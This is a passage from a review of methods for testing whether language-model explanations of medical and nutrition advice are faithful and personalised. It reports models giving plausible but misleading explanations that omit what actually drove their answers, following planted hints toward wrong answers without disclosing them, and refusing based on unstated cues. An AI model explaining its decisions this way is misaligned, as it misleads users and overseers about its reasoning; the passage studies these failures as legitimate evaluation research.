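Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions about hypothetical patients from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They used GPT-4o to identify the facts in each question and write edited versions, then collected 50 answers to each version. The edits removed facts instead of altering them, because it is hard to know how much a small change in a test result should matter. The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, the 90% intervals were wide (0.18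 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the scores don't establish which of these older models was most faithful. They suggest that the explanations contained some information about what influenced the answers, but far from all of it.

One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused fluids and meals. It asked for the best long-term treatment. These are three of the facts that Matton and colleagues tested with Claude:

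| Fact | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's alertness had the largest effect on the model's answer, but the explanations never mentioned it, so a physician reading them would have had no reason to ask whether it should have so much influence.

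Matton and colleagues found another kind of omission in GPT-4o's explanations of its answers to questions about social stereotypes. When a question mentioned that one man was rich and another poor, GPT-4o declined to say which was incompetent and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often picked one of the men, although the remaining evidence was just as ambiguous. Its refusal therefore depended on the mention of wealth, which its explanation left out. Similarly, a model that refuses most foods once a disease is mentioned could cite sodium as the reason and leave out the effect of the disease being mentioned.

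### When several facts each suffice

Removing a fact may leave a verdict unchanged even if the fact influenced it. Suppose model C refuses any food that is high in sodium or has a salty-sounding name, and it is given a food with both. Changing either one alone still produces a "no", because the other is enough for a refusal. The model therefore seems to have used neither. The verdict changes to "yes" only when both are changed at once.

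This problem affects the most striking result for newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They required each model to list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

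The other 90% of the steps could still be accurate reports, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, light skin and unusual white blood cells, and a competent physician could probably still name the disease without the silver hair. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on each step's influence.

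They also report that removals "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. They interpret this as a sign that the reasoning was made up afterwards. But ChatGPT started with only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. Its accuracy fell by about two points overall, so the removals spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

Testing combinations of facts solves the problem in principle, but even ten facts form 45 pairs. An easier remedy is to measure how often the model gives each verdict instead of recording a single verdict. If removing the sodium value lowers the share of "no" answers from 98% to 80%, the value had some influence, even though the usual verdict is still "no".

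### Adding a misleading cue

Experimenters can also add a cue that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to the same 100 questions. ChatGPT chose the suggested answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a benchmark of seven models, separately scores whether a model resists a misleading cue and whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue. Separate scores are useful because the two can differ. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, Claude mentioned the hint most often but followed it more often than ChatGPT did.

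In nutrition, the cue could be a hopeful remark from the user, such as "I'm sure this soup is fine for me." If that remark changes the model's verdict to "yes" and the explanation mentions only the soup's vegetables, the model is repeating the user's opinion with a nutritional reason added.

A cue test cannot show whether an explanation is faithful if the model ignores the cue. Afolabi and colleagues also tried worked examples in which the right answer was always B. The models then wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases, so there was hardly any influence for the explanations to report. As models become harder to mislead, such tests will detect fewer unfaithful explanations, whether or not the explanations have become more faithful.

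### Removing or corrupting the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If the answer depends on this text, damaging the text should make the answer less accurate. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice medical questions. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted filler, and had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. The researchers also had nine of the models answer without writing any reasoning, which typically did not lower accuracy.

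The models could still read the question, so they could have worked out the answer without the damaged text. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The results do show that the written steps were mostly unnecessary for getting these questions right, but most of the models were small, and easy questions need little reasoning.

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, in one case changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning was available, the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9%, the reasoning did not mention it and the answer stayed the same, which Xu and colleagues call decoupling.

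This figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Some edits changed only the patient's age or sex. If these details did not affect the answer, a faithful explanation could leave them out, just as model A left out the woman's age. The evidence is strongest where the reasoning repeats a fact that the question no longer contains.

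Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative", rather than unfaithful, if it doesn't drive the answer. Unfaithful reasoning must also misdescribe what did drive the answer, and their tests don't establish that it does.

A change in the model's answer after someone alters its reasoning can also mislead, because the model may simply be deferring to whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical models that read images, argues that such tests need controls for this deference. One possible control is to present the same altered reasoning as another person's opinion and check whether the answer changes just as often, which would mean the test has measured deference.

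### LExT: plausibility and faithfulness in one score

LExT, the framework by Shailya and colleagues, combines several of these tests with comparison to a reference. Its plausibility score is the average of correctness, which is mostly similarity to an expert's explanation, and consistency, which measures how little that similarity varies when the model answers again or gets a reworded question. Its faithfulness score has three parts:

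- **Question answering.** A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model decides whether the explanation answers them.
- **Counterfactual stability.** The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite verdict. The tested model gets 1 point if it then changes its verdict, 0 if it gives no meaningful response and −1 if it keeps its verdict. The average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
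- **Contextual faithfulness.** The tested model names five key words, and the researchers remove all of them. If it still gives a verdict, it scores 0. If it admits that it can't tell, the researchers remove the words one at a time, and the score is the share of these trials in which it again answers "unknown".

The final LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, so it is low if either is low. In an example about kidney transplants, an explanation by Gemma, a small Google model, had a BERTScore of 0.89 and a plausibility of 0.87. Its faithfulness was only 0.47, so its LExT score was 2 × 0.87 × 0.47/1.34, or 0.61.

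Shailya and colleagues compared six small models on pain treatment cases from QPain and questions about research abstracts from PubMedQA. The first three models in the table have extra medical training.

| Model | QPain: P | F | LExT | PubMedQA: P | F | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
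| MMed-Llama3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Gemma, Llama 3, MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral score within 0.03 of each other on plausibility on the QPain dataset, but their faithfulness scores range from 0.23 to 0.58. Gemma has the highest plausibility on both datasets, but its faithfulness is 0.23 on QPain's patient cases and 0.65 on the research abstracts. A developer who tested Gemma only on the abstracts would have overestimated its faithfulness on patient cases.

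The plausibility scores overstate how well weak models perform. Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Because consistency is at least 0.96 for every model, plausibility stays near or above 0.6 even when correctness is poor, as with Meditron's 0.33 on QPain.

The name "faithfulness" also overstates what the other half of LExT measures. Its question-answering part tests whether the explanation is informative, not whether it caused the verdict. Counterfactual stability gives a higher score to a model that accepts an argument someone else has reversed, so a model that defers to any text would score well. Contextual faithfulness, which is tested by removing key words, comes closest to a true intervention, but a model can pass by answering "unknown" too readily. Meditron did this and scored 0.59 on QPain, although its other faithfulness scores there were the lowest of the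 six models. The published totals also don't always match their parts; Llama 3's three faithfulness scores on QPain average 0.46, but the published figure is 0.58. LExT's separate scores are therefore more useful than its total.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. A reader told that model A rejected the soup because of its sodium can predict that it will accept a version with 60 milligrams, but the same prediction about model B would be wrong.

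Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted its judgement on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

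gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, with gains of 11% to 37%. But depending on the model, 6% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them.

A plausible reason might help a reader even if it didn't come from the model that gave the answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the substitutes kept about 88% to 95% of the gain. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit came from reasons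 that any capable model could have supplied.

These tests also address the objection that edits can create unnatural inputs. A miso soup with 60 milligrams of sodium is unusual, so a model might treat the figure as an error and rely on the name. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method produced medically inconsistent patient descriptions when they applied it to breast cancer cases. They instead used real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Similar cases are easy to find in food databases, which list many versions of the same dish. However, real foods may differ in several ways at once. For example, a reduced-salt soup may also have a different name.

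A second safeguard is to check how often harmless edits, such as paraphrases, change the answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, edits that were meant to matter changed GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time, while harmless edits changed it about 8% of the time (calculated from their scores). Without that comparison, the 10% might look like a response to medical facts.

Explanations may help people predict a model's answers less than they help other language models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing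 on the model's next answer. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the researchers altered the questions by adding context, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the altered questions.

A model can also make the prediction itself. A developer could ask model B what change would reverse its verdict, make that change and ask again. If model B names a lower sodium content but still rejects the lower-sodium soup, its explanation is wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often name changes that reverse their decisions. Prompting models with a rationale made the explanations more convincing, because the proposed changes were smaller and closer to those people would choose, but less faithful, because the changes were less likely to reverse the decision.

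### Building the explanation from the decision

Developers can avoid some of these problems by generating the recommendation first and then having a language model describe the actual grounds for it. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) do this in *FIRE* for hotels, films and restaurants. A conventional prediction program estimates whether the user will like an item, based on needs and features mentioned in past reviews. A method called SHAP then estimates how much each input raised or lowered the prediction, averaging its effect over different combinations of the other inputs. Finally, a language model turns the most influential inputs into an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

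Earlier systems learned to imitate users' reviews, which contain the reviewers' reasons rather than the reasons behind the program's output. Xie and colleagues found in 2022 that several of these systems could barely distinguish a review from a version with the opposite sentiment. FIRE's closest competitor, PRAG, retrieves real reviews, so its explanations mention concrete details such as a leaky shower. Sani and colleagues describe PRAG as faithful to the data and FIRE as faithful to the model.

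FIRE's evaluation only partly supports that description. For hotels, its explanations named the same user need as the person's own review in 56% of cases, compared with 30% to 46% for the other systems. But this again compares the explanation with a reference, and a review can't show what influenced the program. FIRE's faithfulness comes from its design, and the language model can still add errors when it connects the inputs, such as the claim that spacious bathrooms would enhance a guest's "connectivity needs". Researchers could test the final text by changing the features it mentions and running the prediction again.

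Tessa, Cidjeu and colleagues (2026), in *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System*, apply SHAP to food but pay less attention to how the real decision was made. Their recommender follows rules written by nutrition experts, so its true reasons are already available, but the system doesn't report them. It trains simpler models to imitate the recommendations, extracts the important features from these models and gives them to a language model with a prompt that begins "Convince me that". Nineteen people rated the results, and GPT-4's explanations averaged almost 4 out of 5, which is a measure of plausibility. In the paper's own example, the system recommends spaghetti carbonara as a fit for the user's vegetarian diet, although the dish is normally made with cured pork.

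A nutrition assistant could use a simpler design in which a program applies the dietary rules, records which ones decided the verdict and passes only those to the language model. This would make the reasons traceable, although the rules could still be wrong. The design doesn't work if the language model makes the decision itself, because there is then no record of what decided the verdict.

### Does the user need a faithful explanation?

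The woman with hypertension asked about soup, not about how a language model works. If the soup is too salty for her, model B's reply gives her the right advice and a sound reason. Xie and colleagues accept that some uses of a system don't require faithful explanations. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning that didn't produce the answer may still help a reader check it. Human experts do something similar when they recognise a problem at a glance and find the textbook reason afterwards.

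This is a good argument for a single reply that somebody has checked, but it is weaker for an assistant that answers thousands of people, because nobody checks each reply. Model B's reason is true only as long as salty names go with salty foods. Its accuracy on ordinary soups doesn't show how it will judge a reduced-salt soup, or a salty soup with a harmless name. It would approve the salty soup, which could harm her.

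People also use a model's explanations to make later decisions. If the explanation cites sodium but the model rejected a soup because of its name, the user may conclude that the model has checked the sodium in everything it approves. A developer who believes the explanation will look for errors in the sodium data and won't test whether food names affect the answer.

Correctness therefore matters most to the person reading one reply. Whoever decides that the system can answer without supervision has the most reason to care about model faithfulness, and can test it properly by running the sodium and name edits on several hundred real foods before release and after each change of model. A user can run a small version of this test by asking about a similar food with less salt.

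## Is the explanation fitted to this person?

Suppose a woman who weighs 70 kilograms and has stage 3 kidney disease asks whether to add a daily protein shake to her diet. She already eats about 50 grams of protein a day, and the shake contains 30. For people at this stage or a later one, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?*, cap protein at 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 56 grams for her. A model can treat her kidney disease in three ways:

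| Treatment of the profile | Reply |
|---|---|
| Mentions it | "It's great that you are looking after yourself with kidney disease. Yes, a shake is an easy way to get protein." |
| Uses it wrongly | "Yes. Diseased kidneys leak protein, so you need the shake to replace what you lose." |
| Uses it correctly | "No. With your kidney disease, you should stay below about 56 grams of protein a day, and the shake would take you to 80." |

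The reply that only mentions her illness could go to anyone if the words "with kidney disease" were removed. The reply about leaking protein depends on her illness, but its conclusion is wrong and its advice is harmful. Counting references to the profile would score all three replies the same. A model can also use a fact correctly without mentioning it, for example by leaving nuts out of a meal plan for someone with a nut allergy.

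### When a physician wrote the reference for this patient

Text-overlap metrics are most likely to measure personalisation when each reference text was written for the individual patient. If the physician who wrote it took account of the patient's illness, a reply that resembles the reference should too.

Shi, Huang and colleagues build on this idea in *Learning Personalized Prompts for Healthcare Guidance*, first released in 2024 and since revised. They collected the records of 2,373 pregnant women from hospitals in and around Wuhan, along with physicians' written recommendations for each woman. Their system predicts a patient's condition from her examination results and finds ten earlier patients with similar results. It puts the prediction and those patients' diagnoses into a prompt, then deletes ten words one at a time. It uses reinforcement learning to find which deletions make the model's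 reply more similar to the physician's text, as measured by BERTScore. GPT-4's average BERTScore was 70.5 with these prompts, compared with 62.8 when it received the examination results directly.

Twenty-five evaluators with medical training, including seven obstetricians, compared anonymous replies from three systems, and the majority preferred the personalised system in 97 of 100 cases. This is good evidence that the system was useful, but weaker evidence that BERTScore measures personalisation. The personalised system ran on GPT-4, while the other two were GLM4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model may explain some of the wins. The evaluators also judged clinical relevance, usefulness and clarity, not whether the advice fitted the patient.

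Shi and colleagues also show three patients with the same predicted condition who received different advice. One received advice that gestational hypertension "may also need attention" because it was common among patients similar to her. Her resemblance to those patients doesn't establish that she was at risk herself.

A small example shows how overlap can miss the part that matters. Suppose a physician wrote this for the woman with kidney disease: "Eat regular meals, choose fresh food over processed food, cook with less salt, and keep protein below 56 grams a day because of your kidneys." Here are three replies and their ROUGE-1 scores (as F1):

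| Reply | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| "Eat regular meals, choose fresh food over processed food, cook with less salt." | 0.68 |
| "With your kidney disease, more than 56 grams of protein daily is too much." | 0.31 |
| The physician's text with "above" instead of "below" | 0.96 |

The reply that copies the general advice but leaves out the clause about her kidneys scores more than twice as high as the one that gives only the advice specific to her. The gap grows as the reference gets longer. If the same 12-word clause were in a 120-word letter, a reply that copied everything else would score 0.95.

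Developers can check whether a reply's overlap score reflects personalised advice by also scoring the reply against the references for other patients with the same condition. If it scores 0.68 against the patient's own reference and an average of 0.66 against the others, nearly all of the similarity comes from general advice. Developers can also mark the patient-specific clauses in each reference and check whether the reply contains them, which makes the overlap score unnecessary.

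Comparing an assistant with a simple baseline is also useful. In *Rank, Don't Generate*, a study of product recommendations, Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026) had systems choose the reasons most relevant to each user from a list taken from reviews. When the list was limited to the product in question, simple rules based on how often each reason occurred did better on average than trained models. A nutrition assistant might similarly score well by telling everyone with hypertension to avoid salt.

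### Exchanging two people's profiles

A more direct test is to swap two people's profiles and see what changes. Suppose Ana, the woman with kidney disease, and Ben both weigh 70 kilograms, eat 50 grams of protein a day, have hypertension and ask about the same shake. Ben has healthy kidneys and wants to gain muscle. A prompt in *PA-CoT*, a study of nutrition advice by Garmashov, Kulin and colleagues (2026), gives a suggested intake of 1.0 to 1.5 grams of protein per kilogram for weight gain, or 70 to 105 grams a day for Ben.

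| Part of the reply | With Ana's profile | With Ben's profile | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | 80 g of protein is above the limit of 56 g | 80 g is within the target of 70 to 105 g | Yes |
| Protein in the shake | 30 g | 30 g | No |
| Daily sodium limit | 2,300 mg | 2,300 mg | No |

The experimenter swaps the profiles but not the messages. If Ben's message mentions his gym, a model might approve the shake for that reason even when given Ana's profile. Asking each person's question only with their own profile would not reveal this.

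The experimenter needs two scores, one for the changes the model should make and one for the items it should keep. A model that ignores the profile makes neither of the two required changes but keeps both other items. A model that gets the verdict and reason right but invents a stricter sodium limit for Ana makes both changes but keeps only one item. As with the interventions in the previous section, the experimenter has to repeat each question to separate the effect of the profile from random variation.

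Some people have reasons both to limit protein and to eat more of it. If Ana also wanted to gain muscle, her limit would be 56 grams and her target at least 70, so no amount of protein would satisfy both. A compromise of 63 grams would break both rules. When limits conflict, Wu and colleagues keep the upper limit and leave the lower one to clinical judgement. A well-fitted reply would therefore advise against the shake, explain the conflict and suggest seeing a dietitian.

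Researchers have tried similar swaps outside health. *PRIME* (2025) describes a system that learns from a user's earlier posts. It performed worse on every measure when given another user's profile, which shows that it used the profiles. *Less Is Personal* (2026) adds a stricter control by replacing a user's record with someone else's record of similar content. If performance stays the same, the original record was probably helping as a worked example rather than as information about the user.

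Irrelevant personal details should not change the advice, so a model can respond strongly to a person's profile and still personalise badly. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.7 million model outputs in which a patient's social or demographic identity alone changed recommendations for tests, referrals and urgency of care.

Outsiders can't easily run these tests on consumer chatbots. According to *Testing the Black Box* (2026), companies don't disclose whether location, earlier conversations, account history or other signals influence the answers, and researchers can't always fully reset a session. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether a difference between two answers comes from the profile, a hidden signal or chance.

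### Turning personal requirements into rules

Many personal requirements are explicit enough for a program to check. Wu and colleagues' system, Noura, takes its rules from five clinical guidelines and the US labels of 20 drug products. Each rule records whom it applies to, what information it needs, what it limits or forbids, how serious a violation is, and its source. For example, people taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, must avoid grapefruit, and people taking warfarin must keep their vitamin K intake close to its usual level. An independent dietitian approved the rules.

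Wu and colleagues tested 13 models on seven-day meal plans for 150 participants in NHANES, the health survey that NGQA also uses. When the models simply wrote a plan, fewer than 3% of the plans passed every check. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, and these are its results under four conditions:

| Condition | Plans that passed every check |
|---|---|
| Writes the plan directly | 2.7% |
| Receives the rules in the prompt | 8.0% |
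| Can choose to use a checking tool | 0.0% |
| A program adjusts portions, checks the plan and requests revisions | 90.7% |

Knowing the rules evidently wasn't enough, and the model called the checking tool for only nine of the 150 people. Plans improved greatly when a program always checked them and returned the errors.

The 97% of plans that failed were not necessarily dangerous, because a plan also failed if it had too little variety, repeated a food on more than four days, or departed too far from the person's usual diet. Critical violations, such as aged cheese for a person taking an MAO inhibitor (a type of antidepressant), affected 14% to 33% of participants, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues chose these participants to test many rules, so the rate among ordinary users could be lower.

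They also checked each of 187 plans that had passed for its intended recipient against the requirements of 299 other people. Only 25 of the 55,913 pairs passed. In 99% of the pairs, the plan broke a rule that at least 30% of the energy must come from foods the person already eats or close substitutes. Clinical rules failed in 59.5% of the pairs. The plans were therefore fitted much more tightly to people's eating habits than to their illnesses, which a single pass rate would not show.

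A program could use the same rules to check explanations. If a reply limits Ana to 56 grams of protein because of her kidneys, the program can confirm that the kidney rule applies to her and that the number is right. It would flag the same explanation in a reply to Ben because the kidney rule doesn't apply to him. It can also list every rule that the shake breaks for Ana and check whether the reply mentions each one.

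However, advice can satisfy every rule and still be poor. *MetaPlate* (Arefeen, Johnston and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes a system that calculates how much carbohydrate, protein and fat a person's next meal should contain to keep their blood glucose in range, then uses a language model to turn these amounts into a meal. Dietitians rated their willingness to recommend the first meals at 3.45 out of 10, partly because of unrealistic portions and odd combinations of foods. After the researchers added instructions about portions and balanced meals, the rating rose to 7.10.

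Rules based on diagnoses also can't capture how one individual responds to food. *ChatDiet* (Yang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) estimated such responses from about three years of one person's diet, sleep and activity data. The system could then recommend a food containing vitamin B1 because the vitamin seemed to lengthen that person's deep sleep. A program can check that the explanation reports this estimate correctly, but not that the vitamin caused the longer sleep, because other habits may have changed on the same days.

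### Rating personalisation separately

Where no rule applies, a grader can rate personalisation on its own scale. Garmashov and colleagues did this with 200 nutrition questions from medical forums. They compared 12 ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, all of which gave it the user's profile. Their own method, PA-CoT, has the model identify the important points in the profile before it writes an answer, and it checks the answer for safety afterwards. An LLM judge gave all the scores, from 1 to 5:

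| Criterion | Lowest average | Highest average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (agreement with a reference answer) | 3.37 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 3.07 | 3.87 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 3.83 | 4.68 | 0.85 |
| Personalisation | 2.34 | 4.71 | 2.37 |

A plain prompt scored lowest on personalisation and PA-CoT scored highest, but their correctness scores were close, at 3.56 and 3.76 respectively. A developer who looked only at correctness would have missed most of the difference between them. GLEN-Bench aims for personalised rationales but doesn't score personalisation separately.

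The judge's scale distinguishes between mentioning a profile and adapting to it. An answer that acknowledges the person's situation but gives generic advice scores 2, and the top score requires advice that "would change for different user". However, the judge was given only one answer for one user, so it could not check whether the advice would change. Swapping profiles between users would test this directly.

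The scale also doesn't require the model to use the profile correctly. In one example, a 28-year-old man who had been tired for years reported a testosterone level of 375 nanograms per decilitre. PA-CoT's answer treated this as low for his age and a probable cause of his tiredness, and the judge gave it 4 for personalisation because it linked his symptoms to his data. But a common cut-off for low testosterone is 300, so many doctors would consider his level normal. The answer did sensibly refer him to a specialist.

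LLM judges of personalisation may also be unreliable in ways that go beyond the biases described earlier. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four judges with real users of a tool that writes personalised research reports. The judges were no better at predicting whether users would be satisfied than a rule that always chose the more common answer.

### Human ratings of personalised recommendations

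Human ratings are available from a study of recommendations for films and for local businesses reviewed on Yelp. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang had 30 graduate students rate how well explanations were tailored to a user's history (personalisation) and grounded in it (faithfulness). These are the results for films:

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Personalisation (1 to 5) | Faithfulness (1 to 5) |
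|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL (wrote the references) | 0.295 | 0.289 | 3.29 | 2.92 |
| Prism | 0.257 | 0.359 | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Prism without user data | 0.248 | 0.355 | 3.63 | 4.05 |
| PEPLER | 0.213 | 0.325 | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| BART-Base | 0.176 | 0.269 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| Att2Seq | 0.171 | 0.259 | 3.02 | 2.91 |

On films, FLAN-T5-XXL has high ROUGE-L but low faithfulness, and it ranks only fourth on personalisation. On local businesses, it again ranks first on ROUGE-L, but it ranks fifth on personalisation and last on faithfulness.

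Most of the disagreement that Zhang presents as a warning about ROUGE comes from FLAN-T5-XXL, the system that wrote the references. Without it, ROUGE-L ranks the other five film systems in the students' order on both qualities, and on local businesses it reverses only the bottom two. BERTScore matches the students' order for personalisation on films even with FLAN-T5-XXL included.

The metrics were much less informative about the size of the differences. Removing Prism's learned representation of each user lowered its personalisation rating from 4.07 to 3.63, but its BERTScore by only 0.004. Even a large loss of personalisation can therefore have little effect on the score if the style stays the same.

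The problem with the references also applies to health. If a hospital has a language model write its reference explanations, overlap scores will favour that model and others that write like it, even when it makes mistakes. The student ratings apply less well, because a student can see whether a film resembles others in somebody's history, but judging whether 56 grams is the right limit for Ana takes clinical knowledge.

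Health advice also differs from film recommendation because some options are harmful. When Zhang gave Prism a randomly chosen film, *Seven Samurai*, it described the samurai epic as a comedy about sex and relationships. Zhang considers such failures useful because they expose a poor recommendation, but a patient may not recognise an invented benefit of an unsuitable food. A health assistant therefore needs to be able to reject a food when asked to explain why it was recommended.

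### Invented personal facts

A reply can seem well fitted because it contains personal details that the user never gave. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for texts such as a dating profile or a gift suggestion. A separate model then sorted every claim about the person into four types, and it agreed closely with a human annotator (kappa 0.86). The same types apply to dietary advice, for example if a user has said only "I have diabetes and I work nights":

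| Type | Claim in the reply |
|---|---|
| Grounded | "You work nights." |
| Reasonable (one common-sense step) | "You probably eat some meals at night." |
| Stereotype | "Like most night workers, you live on snacks from vending machines." |
| Fabricated | "You have been skipping your insulin." |

Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or fabrications. The rate was 27% for choosing a gift and 59% for describing the person's apartment, which none of the three facts covered. Dietary advice may produce fewer such claims because it doesn't ask the model to imagine somebody's home, but one invented detail about insulin could do more harm than several about an apartment.

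Asking the models how much they had invented was a poor way to compare them. Those that reported the least invention tended to make the most unsupported claims, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. An attribution check against the user's profile is safer. This check matters even more when an assistant has a memory, because an invented habit can become part of the profile and influence later advice. In a small pilot with two fictional people, most models kept adding inferred facts, and those that added them fastest rarely removed any.

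### Missing facts, and when to ask

Advice can also be wrong for a person because the model, or the evaluator, lacks an important fact. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. An LLM judge rated the safety of each conversation twice, once on its own and once with what the user revealed in earlier conversations. With this background, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe for that user. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since exercise that is harmless for most people can be risky after surgery.

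These are a model's judgements of risk, not observed injuries. The judge may also rate any advice more strictly after reading about a user's illnesses. Rating the same conversations with another user's background would show how much of the increase this explains.

More information about the user helps but may not be enough. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) added personal details to requests for health and financial advice. For the most vulnerable users, safety ratings rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, but they were still about a point lower when the judge had the user's full circumstances than when it didn't.

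Missing data also affects the tests, because when Noura lacks the information to check a rule, it records the rule as unresolved but can still pass the plan. If Ana's record doesn't include her kidney disease, the tests won't find that the shake breaks a rule for her. Results should therefore list unresolved rules beside the pass rate.

PA-CoT's profiles were only about 20% complete. One profile, for a 16-year-old who wanted to lose weight, lacked height, activity level and calorie intake. The prompt includes an instruction to calculate body mass index, which requires height, so a model that followed it would have to invent a height. Garmashov and colleagues designed a step for asking the user for missing facts, but they left it out of their tests because the forum users could no longer reply.

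To avoid unnecessary questions, a model can try the plausible values of a missing fact and ask about it only if the verdict changes. Suppose the model has Ana's weight, diet and goal of gaining muscle, but no information about her kidneys. The answer is "yes" if her kidneys are healthy and "no" if she has stage 3 kidney disease, so the model should ask. It doesn't need to ask about her height, because her protein limits depend on her weight.

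*The Severance Problem* (2026) shows how a benchmark can test whether a model uses or asks about the facts that matter for a particular person. Each invented case comes with three to five facts that a good answer should use or ask about, and two or three whose absence could make the advice unsafe. The judge sees these lists but the model doesn't. Mehta similarly had experts rate clarifying questions separately from personalisation. GPT-4 scored 4.02 out of 5 for its questions. An older system, P5, scored 3.28 because it tended to make a recommendation immediately.

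A benchmark with one fixed reference answer per question can't give a model credit for asking the user for more information. The best reply to Ana may be "Has a doctor ever told you that you have kidney disease?", but it would share almost no words with a reference answer that begins "No, because the shake is high in protein."

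## Does the explanation help the person who receives it?

A model may correctly tell Ana, the woman with kidney disease, that the shake would take her over her protein limit. She might misread the reply, or understand it but drink the shake anyway, or give up the shake but eat more cheese. The quality of the text, her understanding, her choices and her health are separate outcomes, and researchers can measure only the first without involving her.

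Researchers often evaluate only the text a system produces. *SPHERE* (2025) reviews how researchers evaluate systems in which people work with AI. Of the 18 language-processing papers it covers, only 10 measured how well the system worked in a task outside the text itself. Across all the papers reviewed, only two put the system into real use and studied what people did with it.

### A seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot

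Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of language models for nutrition. They started with a chatbot that read people's food diaries and reported their calories and nutrients in fixed templates, then added two features. In one, a language model reworded the templates to vary the conversation. The other offered counselling. If a user wrote "I eat more because of stress", a second model restated the problem, offered comfort, presented it in a positive light and suggested a next step.

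For the counselling, they fine-tuned six models on about 2,400 dietary struggles and about 100,000 supportive replies that experts had annotated. They then compared the models' replies with references. (The paper's "BLEU-1" and "BLEU-3" refer to the number of references, not the length of the n-grams.)

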